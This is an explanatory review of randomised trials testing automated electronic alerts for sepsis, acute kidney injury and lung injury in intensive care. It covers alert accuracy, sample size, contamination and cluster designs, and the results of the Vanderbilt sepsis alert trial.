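# Randomised trials of automated electronic alerts in intensive care: do computerised warnings change patient outcomes?

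## What an automated alert in intensive care is and how it could help a patient

An automated electronic alert is a message that hospital software sends to clinicians when a patient's recorded data meet a set rule or risk score. Many alerts in intensive care concern three conditions that can worsen within hours: sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs; acute kidney injury (AKI), a rapid fall in kidney function; and acute lung injury (ALI), a sudden inflammatory failure of the lungs. Alerts could help because early treatment may work better than late treatment. The early signs are scattered across laboratory reports, nursing charts and ventilator readings, which a computer can check for every patient, day and night. Since the late 2000s, researchers have tested whether alerts improve patient outcomes in trials that randomly determine which patients' warnings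 reach the staff.

### Intensive care and the ward

*What is an intensive care unit?*, by Marshall, Bosco and colleagues, defines an intensive care unit (ICU) as an organised system that gives critically ill patients specialised medical and nursing care, closer monitoring, and several kinds of organ support. Organ support includes ventilators for failing lungs, dialysis for failing kidneys, and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. In its classification, the most basic units offer oxygen, noninvasive monitoring and more nursing than a ward, while the most advanced have the full range of life support.

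The clearest difference between intensive care and a ward is staffing. The standards for British units, set out in the Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine and Intensive Care Society's *Guidelines for the Provision of Intensive Care Services* (2026), require one registered nurse for every patient at the highest level of dependency and one for every two patients at the level below. A doctor or advanced practitioner on site should not normally cover more than eight patients, day or night. The California Code of Regulations also limits an ICU nurse to two patients. In Japan, according to *Hospital and regional variations in intensive care unit admission*, a nurse has two patients in an ICU, four or five in a high-dependency unit, and seven or ten on a general ward.

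An ICU monitor shows heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen continuously, and staff often draw blood several times a day, whereas a ward nurse typically takes a set of observations every few hours. The British guidelines require an ICU's computer record to capture data from monitors and ventilators automatically. They also recommend, but do not require, that the system include warnings about deteriorating patients. One reason the guidelines give is that a single ICU patient may need more than 200 clinical decisions a day.

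Alert software has far more data to work with in an ICU than on a ward, but it has less to add because a trained nurse is already at the bedside.

An electronic alert usually combines several entries from the patient's record, some of them hours old, whereas a bedside monitor's alarm goes off when one live reading crosses a limit.

### The parts of an alert system

Vanderbilt University Hospital in Tennessee ran a sepsis alert in its medical ICU in 2009 that had all the usual parts of an automated alert. *Randomized Trial of Automated, Electronic Monitoring to Facilitate Early Detection of Sepsis* (Hooper, Weavind and colleagues, 2012) describes it in full.

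The software received laboratory results and the observations that nurses entered in the electronic record within seconds of entry. It was designed not to use the live feed from bedside monitors, because a loose sensor or a moving patient can produce a false reading. This introduced a delay of unknown length, since the software could not detect a change such as a fever until a nurse had charted it.

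The software then applied a rule with set thresholds, checking a rolling 24-hour window for a particular combination of abnormal temperature, heart rate, breathing and white cell count. As soon as a patient met the rule, the software texted the pager of the doctor the admitting team had listed as its current contact. It also placed a flag beside the patient's name on the electronic patient list, which every physician caring for that patient could see.

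The doctor then had to acknowledge the message and record whether the patient seemed to have sepsis. If the doctor did not reply within an hour, the software sent a reminder. The software paused further alerts about that patient for seven days after a "yes" and two days after a "no", though the two-day pause ended early if a previously normal temperature or white cell count became abnormal. The message contained no advice on treatment. For patients in the trial's comparison group, the software logged when they met the rule's criteria without notifying anyone, which researchers call a silent alert.

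Other hospitals have made different choices at almost every step. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined two British hospital trusts where the software recalculated its sepsis rule whenever staff entered new observations. *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* describes an alert at the Mayo Clinic's ICU in Jacksonville, Florida, that displayed a yellow triangle in the patient's record and paged the nursing team leader. That nurse decided whether to call the rapid response team, a group of clinicians who come to the bedside of a deteriorating patient. Having a nurse screen the alerts may spare the team false alarms, but it adds a step that can delay the response to a real one.

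Staff see a flag only when they look at the list, whereas a pop-up blocks the screen until they respond. They are therefore more likely to see a pop-up, but also more likely to click it away by habit if it comes often.

### What sets off an alert

**Sepsis.** For about 25 years the standard definition of sepsis was an infection together with signs of the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, or SIRS. A patient has SIRS with at least two of these four:

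- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- a heart rate above 90 beats a minute
- a breathing rate above 20 a minute, or a carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood below 32 mm Hg
- a white cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per cubic millimetre, or more than 10% immature cells

The criteria suit software because each is a number in the patient's record. But they describe inflammation, and the definition also requires infection, which the numbers alone can't establish and a doctor has to judge. A patient in pain after an operation can easily have a pulse of 95 and a breathing rate of 22 without being infected. The Vanderbilt rule excluded such patients by requiring one of the two signs to be an abnormal temperature or white cell count, and it left doctors to judge whether a patient had an infection.

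In 2016 an international task force abandoned SIRS as the test for sepsis because many hospital patients meet its criteria without ever having an infection, and because one in eight patients in Australia and New Zealand who entered intensive care with an infection and new organ failure did not meet them. The task force's paper, *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016), defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction that results from a dysregulated response to infection.

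The replacement measure, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), scores each of six organ systems from zero to four. A rise of two points or more in a patient with an infection counts as sepsis and carries a roughly 10% risk of dying in hospital. For wards and emergency departments, the task force proposed a quicker bedside check called qSOFA, which is positive when a patient has at least two of fast breathing (22 breaths a minute or more), altered mental state, and systolic blood pressure of 100 mm Hg or less. In October 2025, Ranzani, Singer and colleagues updated the organ score in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, with new thresholds and newer forms of organ support. A "sepsis alert" can therefore mean quite different things depending on its date, and an older one will usually include patients with milder illness.

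**Acute kidney injury.** The kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, so its level in the blood rises when they fail. KDIGO (2012), the guideline of the international group Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes, defines acute kidney injury as a rise in creatinine of at least 0.3 mg/dl (26.5 µmol/l) within 48 hours, a rise to at least 1.5 times the patient's baseline within seven days, or less than 0.5 ml of urine per kilogram of body weight per hour for six hours. Alerts based on creatinine are easier to automate, because someone has to measure and chart urine output.

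The Merck Manuals' *Staging Criteria for Acute Kidney Injury (KDIGO 2012)* lists three stages of severity based on creatinine. Stage 1 is the 0.3 mg/dl rise or a level 1.5 to 1.9 times baseline, stage 2 is 2 to 2.9 times baseline, and stage 3 is at least three times baseline or a level of at least 4.0 mg/dl. The following example applies these rules to an invented patient whose normal level is 0.9 mg/dl.

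| Blood sample | Creatinine (mg/dl) | Rise since Monday | Multiple of baseline | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 06:00 | 0.9 | – | 1.0 | none |
| Tuesday 06:00 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | none |
| Tuesday 18:00 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Wednesday 18:00 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Friday 06:00 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3 |

The alert goes out on Tuesday evening, when the level has risen by 0.4 in 36 hours. The 1.5-times rule alone would not have triggered it. A result of 1.3 is also near the upper end of the normal range for men, so a doctor who saw only that number might not be concerned.

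The timing and stage of an alert depend heavily on the baseline creatinine. If the same patient had arrived on Tuesday evening with no earlier results on file, the software would have used 1.3 as the baseline and sent its first alert a day later, on Wednesday, labelled stage 1 instead of stage 2. The software can also overstate the problem in someone with long-standing kidney disease, whose creatinine might drift from 3.9 to 4.2 in two days. That 8% rise may be little more than noise, but it meets the 0.3 rule and is immediately classed as stage 3.

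KDIGO is revising the definition. Its draft guideline, released for public comment until April 27, 2026, is the first major update since 2012 (KDIGO, 2026). The draft adds structural biomarkers, substances that indicate damage to kidney tissue, to the measures of kidney function. KDIGO also suggests that doctors use another blood marker, cystatin C, where creatinine is less accurate. Alert software based on creatinine alone would cover only part of the draft definition.

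An alert for acute lung injury or ARDS depends on the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A healthy person breathing ordinary air, which is 21% oxygen, might have an arterial pressure of 95 mm Hg and so a ratio of about 450 (95 ÷ 0.21). A patient breathing 60% oxygen with an arterial pressure of 90 mm Hg has nearly the same amount of oxygen in the blood but a ratio of 150, which shows that the patient's lungs are working far worse than the blood result alone would suggest.

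Under the 1994 consensus definition, a ratio of 300 or less meant acute lung injury and 200 or less meant acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), provided that a chest X-ray showed shadowing in both lungs and heart failure did not explain it. The 2012 Berlin definition dropped the term "acute lung injury" and extended ARDS to the whole range of 300 or less, with mild, moderate and severe grades divided at 200 and 100. A low ratio cannot establish the diagnosis by itself, because pneumonia in one lung or heart failure can lower it just as far, so a detector also needs to use the X-ray report. Hooper and colleagues cited work from 2009 that had found one such detector accurate. A related kind of alert monitors the ventilator rather than detecting ARDS, and sends a message when breaths are much larger than the recommended 6 ml per kilogram of predicted body weight.

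Some alerts rely on a risk score from a machine-learning model instead of a fixed rule. The model is a formula that developers fit to the records of past patients. It weights many measurements and combines them into a single number, such as the risk of septic shock in the coming hours. People still choose how high the number must be to trigger an alert. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review from 2026, includes a tool in which two models jointly generate a septic shock alert, and another in which a high deterioration score prompts a nurse and a physician to meet briefly about the patient. A model can send a warning before the patient meets any formal definition, but the reason for the warning may be hard to see. With a fixed rule, anyone can check a creatinine of 1.3 against one of 0.9.

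### How often an alert is right

Three measures describe an alert's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition for whom the alert goes off. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition for whom it does not go off. *Positive predictive value*, the measure that staff experience, is the share of alerts that are correct.

The Vanderbilt figures show how easily these measures get confused. Study doctors reviewed the charts and judged which patients had been septic. Of 182 septic patients, 180 had met the rule, a sensitivity of 99%. Of 442 patients who met the rule, 180 were septic, a positive predictive value of 41%. Hooper and colleagues report a specificity of 82% and call it high, but their own counts give 18%, because only 58 of the 320 patients without sepsis did not meet the rule. The 82% is the share of non-septic patients who did meet it. The rule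 missed very little sepsis because nearly every patient on the unit met it, so an alert gave doctors very little information about which patients were septic.

These numbers are also uncertain because the diagnosis is uncertain. Singer and colleagues point out that sepsis has no gold-standard test, so "correct" here means that a doctor who read the chart afterwards agreed.

Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is, as well as on the software. Take an invented alert with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each, and 1,000 patients on units where 30% have the condition. The alert goes off for 270 of the 300 who have it and for 70 of the 700 who do not, so 79% of alerts are correct. Now install the same software on wards where 3% have the condition. It goes off for 27 of the 30 who have it and for 97 of the 970 who do not, and only 22% of alerts are correct. Nothing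 about the software has changed. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

How often an alert is false also depends on what the developers counted when they calculated its specificity. Even a specificity of 99%, if it applies to each hourly check, means that a 12-bed unit with 288 checks a day can expect about three false alerts a day.

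With a risk score, the hospital can choose the threshold that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more true cases but produces more false alerts. Researchers often summarise a score's performance across all thresholds as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who does not, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For the original SOFA score as a predictor of death among ICU patients with suspected infection, the task force found an AUROC of 0.74. The AUROC is useful for comparing scores, but it doesn't show how many false alerts a nurse will get during a shift.

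### From warning to outcome

An alert can help a patient only if it is correct, it gives staff new information, they act on it, they act sooner than they would have without it, and acting sooner is better for the patient.

An alert system can perform reasonably well at each step and still help few patients, because the losses multiply. In an invented example, 40 of 100 alerts are correct, and 20 of those concern patients whose condition staff had not already recognised. Staff act on 15 of the 20. Treatment comes earlier as a result in 10 cases, and the extra time changes the outcome for one patient.

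Developers can use stored records to test whether an alert is correct without showing it to anyone, so evidence about correctness accumulates fastest. It can be mistaken for evidence that the alert improves care. The Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine and Intensive Care Society describe the case for computer systems in "alerting for specific patterns of disease" as well established, but the work they cite for sepsis is a 2018 paper on a model that predicts it. Good prediction is necessary, but a model can predict well without changing how patients are treated.

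In intensive care, it is especially hard for an alert to give staff new information. If the software reads a temperature that a nurse typed in, the nurse already knew it. Alerts are more often correct in an ICU because the conditions they detect are common there, but this also means that staff are already looking for those conditions. Software is more likely to help when it compares results that no one person happens to compare, such as creatinine levels that rise slowly across three shifts while each result looks close to normal.

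Whether staff then act depends partly on the design. The alert has to reach someone who has the authority to treat the patient and is free to do so. It may also include a recommendation. Hooper and colleagues, whose system gave none, suggested pairing alerts with treatment protocols. A correct alert doesn't help if staff have already done what is needed, for example if a septic patient is already on the right antibiotics.

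The time an alert saves is easy to overestimate, because it depends on when staff would have acted without the alert. Say an alert arrives at 10:00 and the patient gets an antibiotic at 11:00. If the doctor would have examined the patient on the 10:30 round anyway and given the drug at 11:15, the alert saved 15 minutes. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the alert, which is the main reason for having a control group. In some cases, though, staff would not act at all without an alert. For example, a ventilator can stay on the wrong setting for days because nobody notices it.

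How much faster treatment helps depends on which of the three conditions the patient has. In sepsis, the infection continues to spread until an effective antibiotic reaches it, so a delay could plausibly lead to deaths, at least among the sickest patients. Overlarge breaths injure the lungs for as long as they continue, so correcting them on the first day prevents more harm than correcting them on the fourth. Speed is least likely to help in kidney injury. Creatinine takes a day or so to rise after the damage, so even an instant alert is late, and doctors can mostly only prevent further injury by stopping harmful drugs and correcting blood pressure and fluids. Acting quickly can also cause harm. A false sepsis alert can lead staff to give antibiotics or several litres of fluid that the patient did not need, and this would count as a success in a trial that measures only how quickly they gave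 them.

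## How alert trials are designed and what they can detect

Researchers planning an alert trial must decide whether to randomise individual patients or whole units, which outcomes to measure, and how many patients to enrol. These choices determine whether the trial can detect a benefit if there is one.

### Randomising each patient at the moment of the alert

In the simplest design, the alert software randomly assigns patients to a visible or silent alert when they first meet the alert criteria. Hooper and colleagues used this design with 442 patients in Vanderbilt's medical ICU.

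ELAIA-1, a trial of kidney injury alerts at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island, used the same approach on a much larger scale. Mutter, Martin and colleagues explain in *Electronic Alerts for Acute Kidney Injury Amelioration (ELAIA-1)* that the records software drew a random number the first time a clinician authorised to write orders opened the chart of a patient with a qualifying creatinine result. The trial enrolled 6,030 patients in under two years.

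Randomising patients when they trigger an alert lets researchers measure time to antibiotics from the same point in both groups. It also limits the comparison to patients who triggered an alert. If researchers randomised patients at admission instead, many would never trigger one, and including them would dilute any effect.

Silent alerts also prevent a less obvious error. If researchers compared only patients whom doctors had diagnosed, the alert group would look healthier even if the alert did not help patients, because alerts prompt doctors to record more cases and the extra ones are probably milder. This error could have arisen in ELAIA-1. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports that doctors listed kidney injury among the patient's problems in 70% of cases with a visible alert and 63% with a silent one.

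### Process outcomes, patient outcomes and sample size

Trials usually need fewer patients to detect a change in a process outcome, such as time to treatment, than a change in deaths, because alerts affect the process more directly and in more patients. But faster treatment does not always help the patient.

Even a process outcome can be hard to measure precisely. Hooper and colleagues designed their trial to detect a 60-minute reduction in the time to a new antibiotic. Assuming a standard deviation of 167 minutes, based on emergency patients, they calculated that they needed 120 septic patients in each group. But they had only 180 septic patients in total, and the times varied far more in the ICU. Among usual-care patients who received a new antibiotic, the middle half got it between 2.5 and 21 hours after the silent alert. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups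 was six hours wide, so the trial could neither establish nor rule out a one-hour gain.

Deaths are rarer, so a trial needs many more patients to detect a change in them. Suppose that 10% of patients die under usual care and that an alert would reduce this to 8%. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. They also commonly use a two-sided significance level of 5%, which means a 5% chance of declaring a difference in either direction when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates, the number of patients in each arm is approximately:

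n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. In this example the calculation is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 patients per arm. The answer is very sensitive to the size of the effect:

| Deaths under usual care | Deaths with the alert | Patients needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
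| 10% | 7% | 1,350 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 |

The last row may be the most realistic. In the invented example at the end of the previous section, 100 alerts changed the outcome for one patient. If that patient would otherwise have died, mortality fell by one percentage point.

A trial with about 440 patients in total would have only an 11% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 8%. It would have an 80% chance only if the alert cut mortality from 10% to about 3.4%, an effect very few treatments in medicine could match. A trial of a few hundred patients that finds no significant difference in mortality is therefore very little evidence against a modest benefit or a modest harm.

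A significant result from such a small trial can also overstate the alert's effect. With 220 patients per arm, the observed difference must exceed five percentage points to be significant. If the true effect is two points, any significant result in the alert's favour will be more than twice the true effect.

### Contamination between the arms

In a trial that randomises patients, the same doctor sees alerts for some patients and not for others. A doctor who has learned from the alerts to check creatinine trends will probably check them for everyone. Control patients then get some of the benefit, which trialists call contamination, and the measured difference between the groups shrinks.

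Contamination between trial arms is especially likely in intensive care because so many clinicians care for each patient. When Mutter and colleagues piloted their alert for a month in the medical ICU of Yale New Haven Hospital, they counted a median of 17 clinicians per patient. One nurse practitioner received 78 alerts about 12 patients, which probably affected how that person cared for other patients.

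An alert could also look better than it is if staff who are used to alerts take the absence of one as reassurance and overlook kidney injury in control patients. Mutter and colleagues tried to prevent this by stating in every alert, in capital letters, that it did not appear for all patients.

There is little direct evidence on how much contamination to expect. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* covers 234 reports of mental health trials, where the same therapist may treat both groups. Only 23 measured how many control patients had received the treatment, with a median of 13%. If 13% of control patients got the full benefit of the alert in the example above, control mortality would fall from 10% to about 9.7%, and the trial would need about 4,200 patients per arm instead of 3,200. Enlarging the trial restores its power but, as Wilson and colleagues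 acknowledge, does not remove the bias. The researchers would still measure a fall of about 1.7 percentage points when the true effect was 2.

Mutter and colleagues planned to look for contamination by checking whether control patients' outcomes improved during the trial or were better than outcomes in the year before it. Wilson and colleagues found that the alert's relative effect did not change over time and that control patients died at about the same rate as similar patients had before the trial. These findings are only weak evidence against contamination, because contamination would not affect control patients' outcomes if recognising kidney injury earlier makes no difference to them.

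### Randomising whole units

If researchers randomise whole ICUs, wards or hospitals, clinicians in the control group do not see the alert unless they also work in the alert group. Within a single hospital, clinicians often work in both. Mutter and colleagues rejected randomising wards because consultants saw patients throughout the building, and rejected randomising hospitals because they had only six, ranging from small community hospitals to large referral centres. Hemming and Taljaard (2023) say in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* that a trial can in theory work with four units per arm, but they strongly prefer more and recommend a statistical correction when there are fewer than about 40 in total.

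Randomising units, or "clusters", also requires more patients. Patients in the same ICU share staff, habits and often types of illness, so their outcomes are somewhat alike and each additional patient from that ICU provides less new information. The standard correction, which *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* sets out, is to multiply the sample size by the design effect:

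design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of patients per cluster, and ICC is the intracluster correlation coefficient, which measures how similar outcomes are within a cluster. The ICC is 0 if outcomes in the same cluster are no more alike than outcomes in different clusters, and 1 if everyone in a cluster has the same outcome.

Hughes-Gooding, Baggio and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size requirements and intra-cluster correlations for stepped wedge cluster randomised trials*, measured these quantities in 132 public ICUs in Australia and New Zealand. The average unit had 148 admissions in two months, 10.3% of patients died in hospital within 90 days, and the ICC was 0.011. Even this small ICC gives a design effect of 1 + 147 × 0.011, or 2.6. The trial would therefore need about 8,400 patients per arm instead of 3,200, or 57 ICUs in each arm for two months.

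Running the trial for longer helps little. Over six months, with 444 patients per ICU and the same ICC, the design effect is 5.9 and the trial still needs 43 ICUs per arm. However long it runs, it needs at least 36 per arm, because the number cannot fall below 3,200 × 0.011, or 35.2.

The result also depends heavily on the ICC, which researchers often have to guess. Hughes-Gooding and colleagues cite a review of 59 cluster trials in critical care, of which only 12 reported an ICC. The median was 0.047, which would give a design effect of 7.9 with 148 patients per ICU.

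For an alert meant to reduce deaths, randomising patients is often better than randomising units, despite the contamination. In this example, it needs fewer patients than randomising units for two months unless about four in ten control patients get the full benefit of the alert. Hemming and Taljaard make the same argument about cluster trials in general. They also point out that contamination has a predictable effect, unlike the bias that can arise when people who know a unit's assignment decide which of its patients are eligible. Alert trials can avoid this bias by having the software identify patients in the same way in both groups.

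### Switching units over at different times

In a stepped-wedge trial, all units start with silent alerts and switch to visible ones in random order. This suits hospitals that already plan to install the alert everywhere. SCREEN, a sepsis trial on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, switched five wards every two months. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* that the design lets researchers compare different wards at the same point in time, and each ward before and after its switch.

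Alert periods come later on average than silent ones, so any other change over time can look like an effect of the alert. The table below shows an invented trial of an alert that has no effect, in four ICUs of equal size where mortality is falling for unrelated reasons.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICU A | silent | alert | alert | alert | alert |
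| ICU B | silent | silent | alert | alert | alert |
| ICU C | silent | silent | silent | alert | alert |
| ICU D | silent | silent | silent | silent | alert |
| Mortality in every ICU | 12% | 11% | 10% | 9% | 8% |

Mortality averages 11% across the silent periods and 9% across the alert periods. Comparing only these averages would make the alert appear to reduce mortality by two percentage points, even though ICUs with and without it had the same mortality in any given period. Researchers usually correct for this by including a separate term for each period in the statistical model.

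SCREEN had an extreme form of this problem because Covid-19 arrived partway through the trial. The hospitals turned some wards over to Covid patients, who had a higher death rate, after many wards had already switched to the alert. In *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed to adjust for whether a ward was a Covid ward. But they planned to treat calendar period only as a random effect, which may not fully remove a trend that all the wards shared.

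Stepped-wedge analyses often also assume that the intervention works immediately and that its effect then stays constant, which Hemming and Taljaard compare to a light switch. This assumption seems doubtful for alerts, because staff may need weeks to learn how to respond and may later start to ignore the messages.

On the other hand, the design makes good use of a limited number of units. Hughes-Gooding and colleagues calculate that a trial in 50 ICUs, with five switching every two months, would have 80% power to detect a fall in mortality of 1.1 percentage points from 10.3%. But it would take 22 months and 81,400 patients, and they consider it feasible only if it relies on data that hospitals already collect.

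A hospital with a single ICU cannot randomise units, but it can make the alert visible in one week and silent in the next. Alternating weeks is not true randomisation, because staff can predict which condition comes next and could delay or bring forward a decision. A two-week rota could also mean that the same team always has the alert. Patients who stay across the changeover are exposed to both conditions, and whatever doctors learn in an alert week carries over into the silent one.

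Assigning each period at random would solve the predictability problem but not the carry-over. *Enhanced PeriOperative Care and Health protection programme*, the protocol of a trial on preventing infections after abdominal surgery, describes a version in which the researchers randomise each day at each hospital.

### Blinding and consent

Clinicians cannot be blinded to an alert they are supposed to act on. A placebo alert wouldn't help, since any message about a patient draws attention to that patient. The blinding labels in trial reports are a poor guide to who knew what. Wilson and colleagues call ELAIA-1 "double blinded", although the treating clinicians saw the alerts. The patients did not know that they were in a trial, and the investigators did not know who was in which group until enrolment had finished. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted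 alerts* uses the label "open-label" for the successor trial, ELAIA-2, which tested a similar alert aimed at particular drugs.

How much it matters that clinicians know about an alert depends on the outcome being measured. Deaths are recorded the same way whether or not they know, but knowing could affect when they start dialysis, move a patient to intensive care or write down a diagnosis.

Ethics committees usually let researchers enrol patients in alert trials without their consent. Mutter and colleagues list the American conditions for waiving consent: the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm patients' rights or welfare, the study could not practicably be done without the waiver, and patients receive relevant information afterwards where appropriate.

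The investigators in one trial of kidney injury alerts argued that asking for consent would have ruined the trial. A control patient who learned of the injury from a researcher might mention it to the doctor, which would have the effect of an alert. Asking everyone at admission would have meant approaching many people unnecessarily, because about 90% of hospital patients never develop the condition. The investigators also decided not to inform patients afterwards, partly because many might wrongly conclude that poor care had caused the injury. They considered the risk to patients minimal because the alert only presented information already in the record.

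There is some tension in calling an alert minimal risk while testing whether it prevents deaths, because a message that can change treatment enough to save lives can presumably also change it for the worse. After finding more deaths with the alert at the two non-teaching hospitals in ELAIA-1, Wilson and colleagues wrote that the assumption of minimal risk had "proved incorrect". Randomising whole units does not avoid this problem, and Hemming and Taljaard warn researchers against choosing that design in the belief that it removes the need for consent.

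### One-sided tests, multiple outcomes and composites

Researchers use a two-sided test to look for a difference in either direction and a one-sided test to look only for a benefit. If the result favours the alert, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one, so p = 0.08 becomes p = 0.04 and falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. One-sided testing would also reduce the sample in the mortality example from 3,200 to about 2,500 per arm.

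A one-sided test for benefit cannot identify harm. If more patients died with the alert, the researchers could conclude only that they had not shown a benefit. Such a test is hard to justify for alerts, which can lead to unnecessary treatment or distract staff from more urgent work. A reader can convert a one-sided p-value in favour of an alert to a two-sided one by doubling it.

Measuring many outcomes also makes a false positive more likely. If an alert has no effect and researchers test ten independent outcomes at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant. Researchers usually guard against this by naming a single primary outcome in advance. Mutter and colleagues did this and treated their secondary outcomes as ideas for further research. Analysing the data before a trial ends also raises the risk of a false positive, so Wilson and colleagues lowered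 the significance threshold for their primary outcome from 0.05 to 0.04 to allow for an interim analysis.

Researchers often combine several events into a composite outcome because more patients have at least one of them. In ELAIA-1 the composite was progression to a higher stage of kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. Based on earlier records, the team expected 24.5% of patients to have one of these events and wanted to detect a fall to 19.6%. At 90% power, the formula above (with 1.28 in place of 0.84) gives about 1,500 patients per arm. Detecting a similar 20% relative reduction in deaths alone, from the 8.9% observed under usual care, would need about 4,900 per arm. The team planned for 2,512 per arm, well above the 1,500 needed for its own target, and then added 20% for contamination.

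A composite outcome has the drawback of counting very different events equally. Among usual-care patients in ELAIA-1, 15.5% progressed to a higher stage, 8.9% died and 3.1% had dialysis. Progression therefore influenced the result more than death did, although it may mean only a move from stage 1 to stage 2, such as a creatinine of 1.9 instead of 1.7. An alert can also affect how often doctors look for progression. Doctors repeated the creatinine test within about a day for 87.2% of patients with a visible alert and 85.2% with a silent one. The gap is small, but a larger one could make a harmless alert look harmful, because doctors would find progression they would otherwise have missed.

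### What trial reports should contain

CONSORT is the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, and it has extensions for cluster and stepped-wedge designs. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, published in September 2020, describes another extension, CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items. These require researchers to describe the system clearly, including the instructions and skills that users need, the setting in which it operates, and how its inputs and outputs were handled. Much of this information would be just as useful in a report on a simple rule-based alert, because readers cannot interpret the result without knowing who received the alert and what they were supposed to do in response.

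*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* assesses 65 trials published after the CONSORT-AI checklist appeared. The median trial met 90% of the requirements, although only ten reports mentioned using the checklist, and only three of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. The score measures how completely a trial is reported, so a trial that is far too small can still score highly.

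Reports often omitted the algorithm's version, so a hospital cannot tell whether the product on sale is the one the researchers tested. They also often failed to cite a protocol, which readers need to check whether the researchers chose the primary outcome and a one-sided test before seeing the data.

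## Rule-based sepsis alerts in adult intensive care

Two randomised trials at Vanderbilt provide most of the evidence on rule-based sepsis alerts in adult intensive care. The first compared a visible alert with a silent one. In the second, both groups had alerts, and one group's doctors also had a tool that assessed the patient, explained the guidelines and helped them order treatment. Neither trial found a significant benefit, but both were too imprecise to rule out a useful one.

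### An alert without advice

Between May and August 2009, the Vanderbilt software randomised patients in the medical ICU when they first met its modified SIRS rule there (two or more signs within 24 hours, including an abnormal temperature or white cell count). Hooper and colleagues analysed 220 patients with a visible alert and 222 with a silent one. They timed treatment from each patient's first alert in the ICU, even if the patient had already met the rule in the emergency department or on a ward. Because only the first alert counted for timing, the rules that paused repeat alerts for two or seven days probably mattered little.

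The patients were 55 years old on average. Just under a third were on a ventilator, just under half had very low blood pressure or needed vasopressors, and 48% were already on antibiotics.

Doctors replied to 185 of the 220 first alerts (84%). The median reply came 0.9 hours after the patient met the rule, and a quarter of replies took about three and a half hours or more. Reply times are a poor measure of when doctors became aware of an alert, because a doctor can read a page, treat the patient and reply later. Replies can therefore look slow for a system meant to bring antibiotics forward by an hour, even if doctors saw the alerts promptly. At the Mayo Clinic's ICU in Jacksonville, doctors had to log in to the record to acknowledge a sepsis alert. *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* reports that, among patients there who received the full set of recommended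 early treatments, about four in ten acknowledgements came after the treatment was complete.

Hooper and colleagues' primary outcome was the time to a new antibiotic, meaning either a first antibiotic or a change of drug.

| Outcome | Visible alert | Silent alert | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a new antibiotic | 62% | 60% | – |
| Median time to it, among those who received one | 6.0 hours | 6.1 hours | 0.95 |
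| Mean fluid in the first six hours | 1,019 ml | 964 ml | 0.57 |
| Mean fluid, patients with low blood pressure | 1,589 ml | 1,479 ml | 0.92 |
| Median ICU stay | 3.0 days | 3.0 days | 0.22 |
| Median hospital stay | 5.7 days | 4.7 days | 0.08 |
| Died in hospital | 14% | 10% | 0.29 |

The times to antibiotics were almost identical, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3.8 hours earlier with the alert to 2.2 hours later, so both the planned gain of 60 minutes and an equal loss are well within it. Judging by the width of the interval, the trial would have needed about 18 times as many patients, or around 8,000, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-hour gain. Enrolling them at this trial's pace would have taken the unit about six years.

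In a second analysis, Hooper and colleagues calculated a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly an event happens in two groups. Here a ratio above 1 means that patients with a visible alert received a new antibiotic sooner. After adjustment for sepsis, low blood pressure, severity of illness and existing antibiotics, the ratio was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.27). This analysis uses more of the data than the difference in times because it includes patients who never received a new antibiotic. It makes a large acceleration unlikely, but alerts could still have increased the rate of treatment by a fifth, which a hospital might well want.

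The alert did not clearly affect testing either. The hazard ratio was 1.01 (0.76 to 1.35) for new blood cultures, which are used to detect bacteria, and 0.84 (0.54 to 1.30) for lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues are short of oxygen.

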